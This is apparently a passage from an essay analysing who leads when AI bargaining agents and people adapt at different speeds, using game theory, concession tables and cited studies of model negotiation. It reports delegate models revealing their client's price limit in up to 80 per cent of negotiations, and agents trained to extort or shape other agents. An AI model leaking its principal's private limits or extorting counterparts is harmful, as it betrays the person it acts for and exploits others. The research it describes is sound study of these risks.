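Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker who uses a predictive model to assess many people, as a bank does to score loan applicants. The people change their behaviour to get a better result. Earlier research had assumed that the decision-maker always moves first. Zrnic and colleagues showed that the order depends on how often each side updates.

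Spam is their running example. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails that get past it, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers do best to write emails that will still get through after the retraining, so the spammers lead. Similarly, ride-sharing drivers have logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

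The follower does not necessarily do worse. For logistic regression, a common statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, Zrnic and colleagues found conditions under which both sides prefer the people to lead. Their results require a large gap between the two speeds and assume that people learn to do about as well, on average, as the best single choice in hindsight.

### A fixed policy under pressure

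An agent that runs on a frozen model reacts within minutes, but its policy can stay fixed for months. People who bargain with it often enough will settle into whatever habit works best against the policy as a whole. None of these papers studies this kind of bargaining, but their reasoning suggests that the result depends on how the policy responds to pressure and on who set it.

Among Damore and Gore's hosts, natural selection favours those that do well after their symbionts have adapted. A general-purpose AI model's bargaining, by contrast, is mostly a by-product of other training, plus whatever instructions the deploying company adds. So although a frozen model moves first, perhaps nobody chose its move with the other side's response in mind.

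Policies vary widely in how they respond to pressure. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how people and models conceded when any price between $225,000 and $235,000 would suit both sides. When bargainers could exchange offers but not messages, people scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on a measure of rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, which suggests that it gave way too early, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller. A buyer who had learned to wait would benefit against GPT-4.1-mini but lose time against GPT-4o-mini.

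Some agents also reveal information that a person would otherwise have to wait to learn. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills and private sales for a simulated client against a scripted opponent. The models revealed the client's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. To measure the effect, Liu took a simple programmed agent that secured 70 per cent of the gain available to its client and added one sentence stating the client's limit. The agent's share fell to zero because the opponent then offered exactly that limit and did not move from it.

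An agent programmed never to concede also failed, because the opponent walked out in 97 per cent of cases. Liu had programmed the opponent to leave after repeated unrealistic proposals and to exploit any disclosure fully, so real opponents may punish disclosure and refusal to concede less severely.

### Holding out for six

The earlier example of a model that yields after a set number of refusals also works in the Nash demand game, where an even split is possible. In each of a conversation's T rounds, a person and an agent divide ten units, and each can claim 4, 5 or 6. The agent claims 6 until the person has refused for n rounds, then claims 4 for the rest of the conversation.

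A person who claims 4 throughout earns 4T. A person who holds out for 6 earns nothing for n rounds and 6 in each of the others, which makes 6(T − n). Holding out is better when

6(T − n) > 4T, or n < T/3

In a 12-round conversation, holding out is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives way after fewer than four refusals. The table compares this rule with some simpler policies.

| Agent's policy over 12 rounds | Person's best reply | Person earns | Agent earns |
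|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims 6 | Claim 4 | 48 | 72 |
| Claims 6, drops to 4 after five refusals | Claim 4 | 48 | 72 |
| Always claims 5 | Claim 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Claims 6, drops to 4 after two refusals | Hold out for 6 | 60 | 40 |
| Claims 6, then always what the person's last claim left over | Claim 6 | 66 | 44 |

The agent in the last row adapts to the person immediately and lets the person lead, as the machine that copied the cursor did in the bar game. If claims could go up to 9, the person would claim 9 and leave the agent with 1.

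An agent that always claims 6 looks best in the table, but only because the person's best reply is to accept 4. People in ultimatum games often reject unequal offers, and customers can go elsewhere. Claiming 6 earns more than claiming 5 only if more than five people in six accept it, assuming everyone accepts an even split. Retreating to 5 instead of 4 need not reward holding out. If the agent drops to 5 after three refusals, the person earns 45 by holding out, less than the 48 from accepting at once.

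### When remembering weakens the agent

Suppose the agent records its concession and starts every later conversation at 4. Over M conversations, the person pays the cost of holding out only once, so the condition becomes

6(MT − n) > 4MT, or n < MT/3

If the agent remembers earlier conversations, a person who will have three or more with it gains by waiting for any concession that comes before the end of the first. For example, one agent gives way after five refusals in a 12-round conversation. If it forgets each conversation, people accept 4, and it earns 720 over ten conversations with the same person. If it remembers having given way, the person holds out once and the agent earns 460. Forgetting protects this agent because the person would have to refuse five times in every conversation to get the concession.

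Forgetting does not protect an agent that gives way too easily, because the person can remember instead. A person seldom knows n in advance. Suppose they think the agent will either drop to 4 after two refusals or never drop. They can test this by refusing twice and going back to 4 if nothing happens, which loses them 8 units if the agent never drops. In a single conversation, the test is worthwhile only if they think the chance that the agent will drop is above 40 per cent. If they expect ten conversations and will remember the result, the threshold falls to 6 per cent, even though the agent forgets everything. If the agent remembers too, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

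The effect of memory also depends on what the agent writes down. A note that a customer accepted 4 after one refusal could make the agent firmer with that customer next time.

### A single deal with a stranger

In a single deal, neither side has time to learn about the other, so the timescale that governs the agent is that of the last change to its policy. This may be the latest release or, if the company has since rewritten the agent's instructions, that revision. The timescale that governs the person is the much longer period over which they learned to bargain with other people.

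In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over several issues at once. When they told a model what its partner valued, the model used this accurately in its reasoning, but its results did not reliably improve. The final agreements followed the opening offers much more than they followed what the two sides valued. A stranger who happens to open with a high demand may therefore do well without knowing anything about the model.

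A person also loses less by waiting in a single sale than in the example with T rounds, where every refused round destroys ten units. In a sale the units remain after a refusal, and the person loses only some time. If the time lost to each refusal is worth a quarter of a unit to the person, holding out for 6 beats accepting 4 as long as the agent gives way in fewer than eight refusals. A patient person would then get 6 from an agent that gives way after two or three.

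### A long relationship with memory

If an agent keeps notes about a regular customer, the agent and the customer can both change after every conversation, so the memory's timescale governs. The notes determine what the agent offers this customer, though its weights still determine how it uses them.

Separation of timescales works poorly here because neither side is much slower than the other. The results of Damore and Gore and of Zrnic and colleagues therefore don't apply, and the starting point probably matters more. *From friend to foe and back* shows how relative speed affects such a system. It studies hosts and partners whose relationship can become either mutually beneficial or harmful, and compares equal speeds with speeds twenty times apart in either direction. As in the insist/yield game, relative speed moved the boundary between the basins of attraction but not the end points.

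A company can partly choose its place in this ordering. If it stops its agent from recording concessions, the agent changes only when the company revises its instructions, and the customer becomes the faster side. The holding-out example suggests doing this only if the agent's policy is reasonably firm. An agent that drops to 4 after two refusals would be just as easy to beat without those records, and it could not identify the customers who were beating it.

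### A custom among many users of one model

If people change their habits much faster than the model changes its policy, the release cycle governs a market-wide convention. The model is then the slower side for everyone at once, and people settle into the best reply to its policy.

If people bargain with the model only occasionally, a new release can arrive before most of them have adapted to the old one. Their habits then change more slowly than the model does. A developer that adjusted each release to earn the most from current habits would be following its users, even though its model stayed frozen for months at a time. We therefore learn little from the length of the release cycle until we know how many people change their habits in that time. The previous section's estimates range from almost nobody to nearly everyone.

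A company that rewrites its agent's instructions every week can also lose the lead. Suppose it reviews last week's deals and has its agent claim whichever of 4 and 6 would have earned more. The company will switch to 4 once more than a third of its customers hold out for 6. Those customers have moved first, as the drivers did. But one customer among thousands barely affects the weekly figures and bears the full cost of refusing, so mainly large buyers and people who can act together can realistically lead this way.

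It also matters whether customers can tell companies' agents apart. If a shop has its own regulars, as a host has its own symbionts, and its agent holds firm, the regulars learn to yield and the shop earns 2 in the insist/yield game. Customers who move between shops and treat every agent alike respond to the agents' average behaviour. If most agents yield, these customers learn to insist, and a single shop whose agent also insists earns nothing from them. That shop can gain from firmness only if many other shops become firm too, or if customers learn to recognise its agent.

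### Agents built on different models

When two agents on frozen models deal with each other and keep no memory of past deals, neither learns anything lasting. The terms they reach depend on how their policies interact and stay the same until an operator changes one of the agents. The governing timescale is therefore the time until the first release or revision on either side.

Some combinations will work badly for as long as they last. Affonso measured how likely models were to cooperate, given the other player's last move, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

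| Model | Cooperates after the other cooperated | Cooperates after the other defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both defected once, the chance that at least one of them would cooperate in the next round would be only about 5 per cent, so a single mistaken defection could end cooperation for the rest of their game. This estimate assumes that the rates would hold if the two models played each other, which the study did not test, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against simple programs. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more after the other side defects, so an operator who noticed this could gain by having its own agent defect.

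Operators may be slow to notice that their agent is doing badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a classified-ads marketplace that the company ran for a week among its employees, partly to see whether stronger models would have an advantage when AI agents negotiated with each other. According to Liu, such pilots found that model quality affected prices but that users did not notice the difference. Users who don't notice have little reason to replace their agent, so a poor policy may last until the next release changes it for some other reason.

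An operator that does study the other side can gain a great deal. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. One agent learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adjust to it. The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent only against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by getting it to keep cooperating on unequal terms. The frozen agent's weights did not change at all, which is the slowest possible timescale, but they made it give way. Researchers have also begun to train language models to anticipate how a partner will learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that such agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone, either to exploit a partner or to bring about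 cooperation.

### Is one agent a population?

The Red King effect describes populations, so it only partly applies to an AI agent, which is a single actor with a policy. A frozen model has no members that copy each other, and how often it insists is fixed. Figures such as the slow group's 56 per cent of starting points are therefore not estimates of the chance that a model will get the better share.

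The argument about who moves first still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't need two populations. Zrnic and colleagues applied it to a single decision-maker facing many people. Chasnov and colleagues tested it with one machine and one person at a time, and the machine that revised its policy slowly steered people to its own best outcome. The argument requires only that the fast side has time to settle between the slow side's changes. To benefit from moving first, the slow side must also have a policy that does well once the fast side has settled.

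A population of agents with policies can still evolve in the ordinary sense. In *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012), the members of a population are policies that react to what a partner did in the previous round. Within a single population, extortion cannot be an outcome of evolution and can gain a foothold only if the population is very small. Between two separate populations, it can emerge in the one that evolves more slowly. Members react every round however slowly their population evolves, so the original theory also allows quick reactions alongside slow evolution.

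The population models fit AI agents best when many companies run agents with different instructions and drop the ones that earn little. The mix of company policies can then change, and a difference in adaptation speed between companies and customers can have roughly the same effect as one between species. For one agent and one customer, it is clearer to ask which side leads, because calling the agent a Red King suggests that being slow is an advantage in itself.
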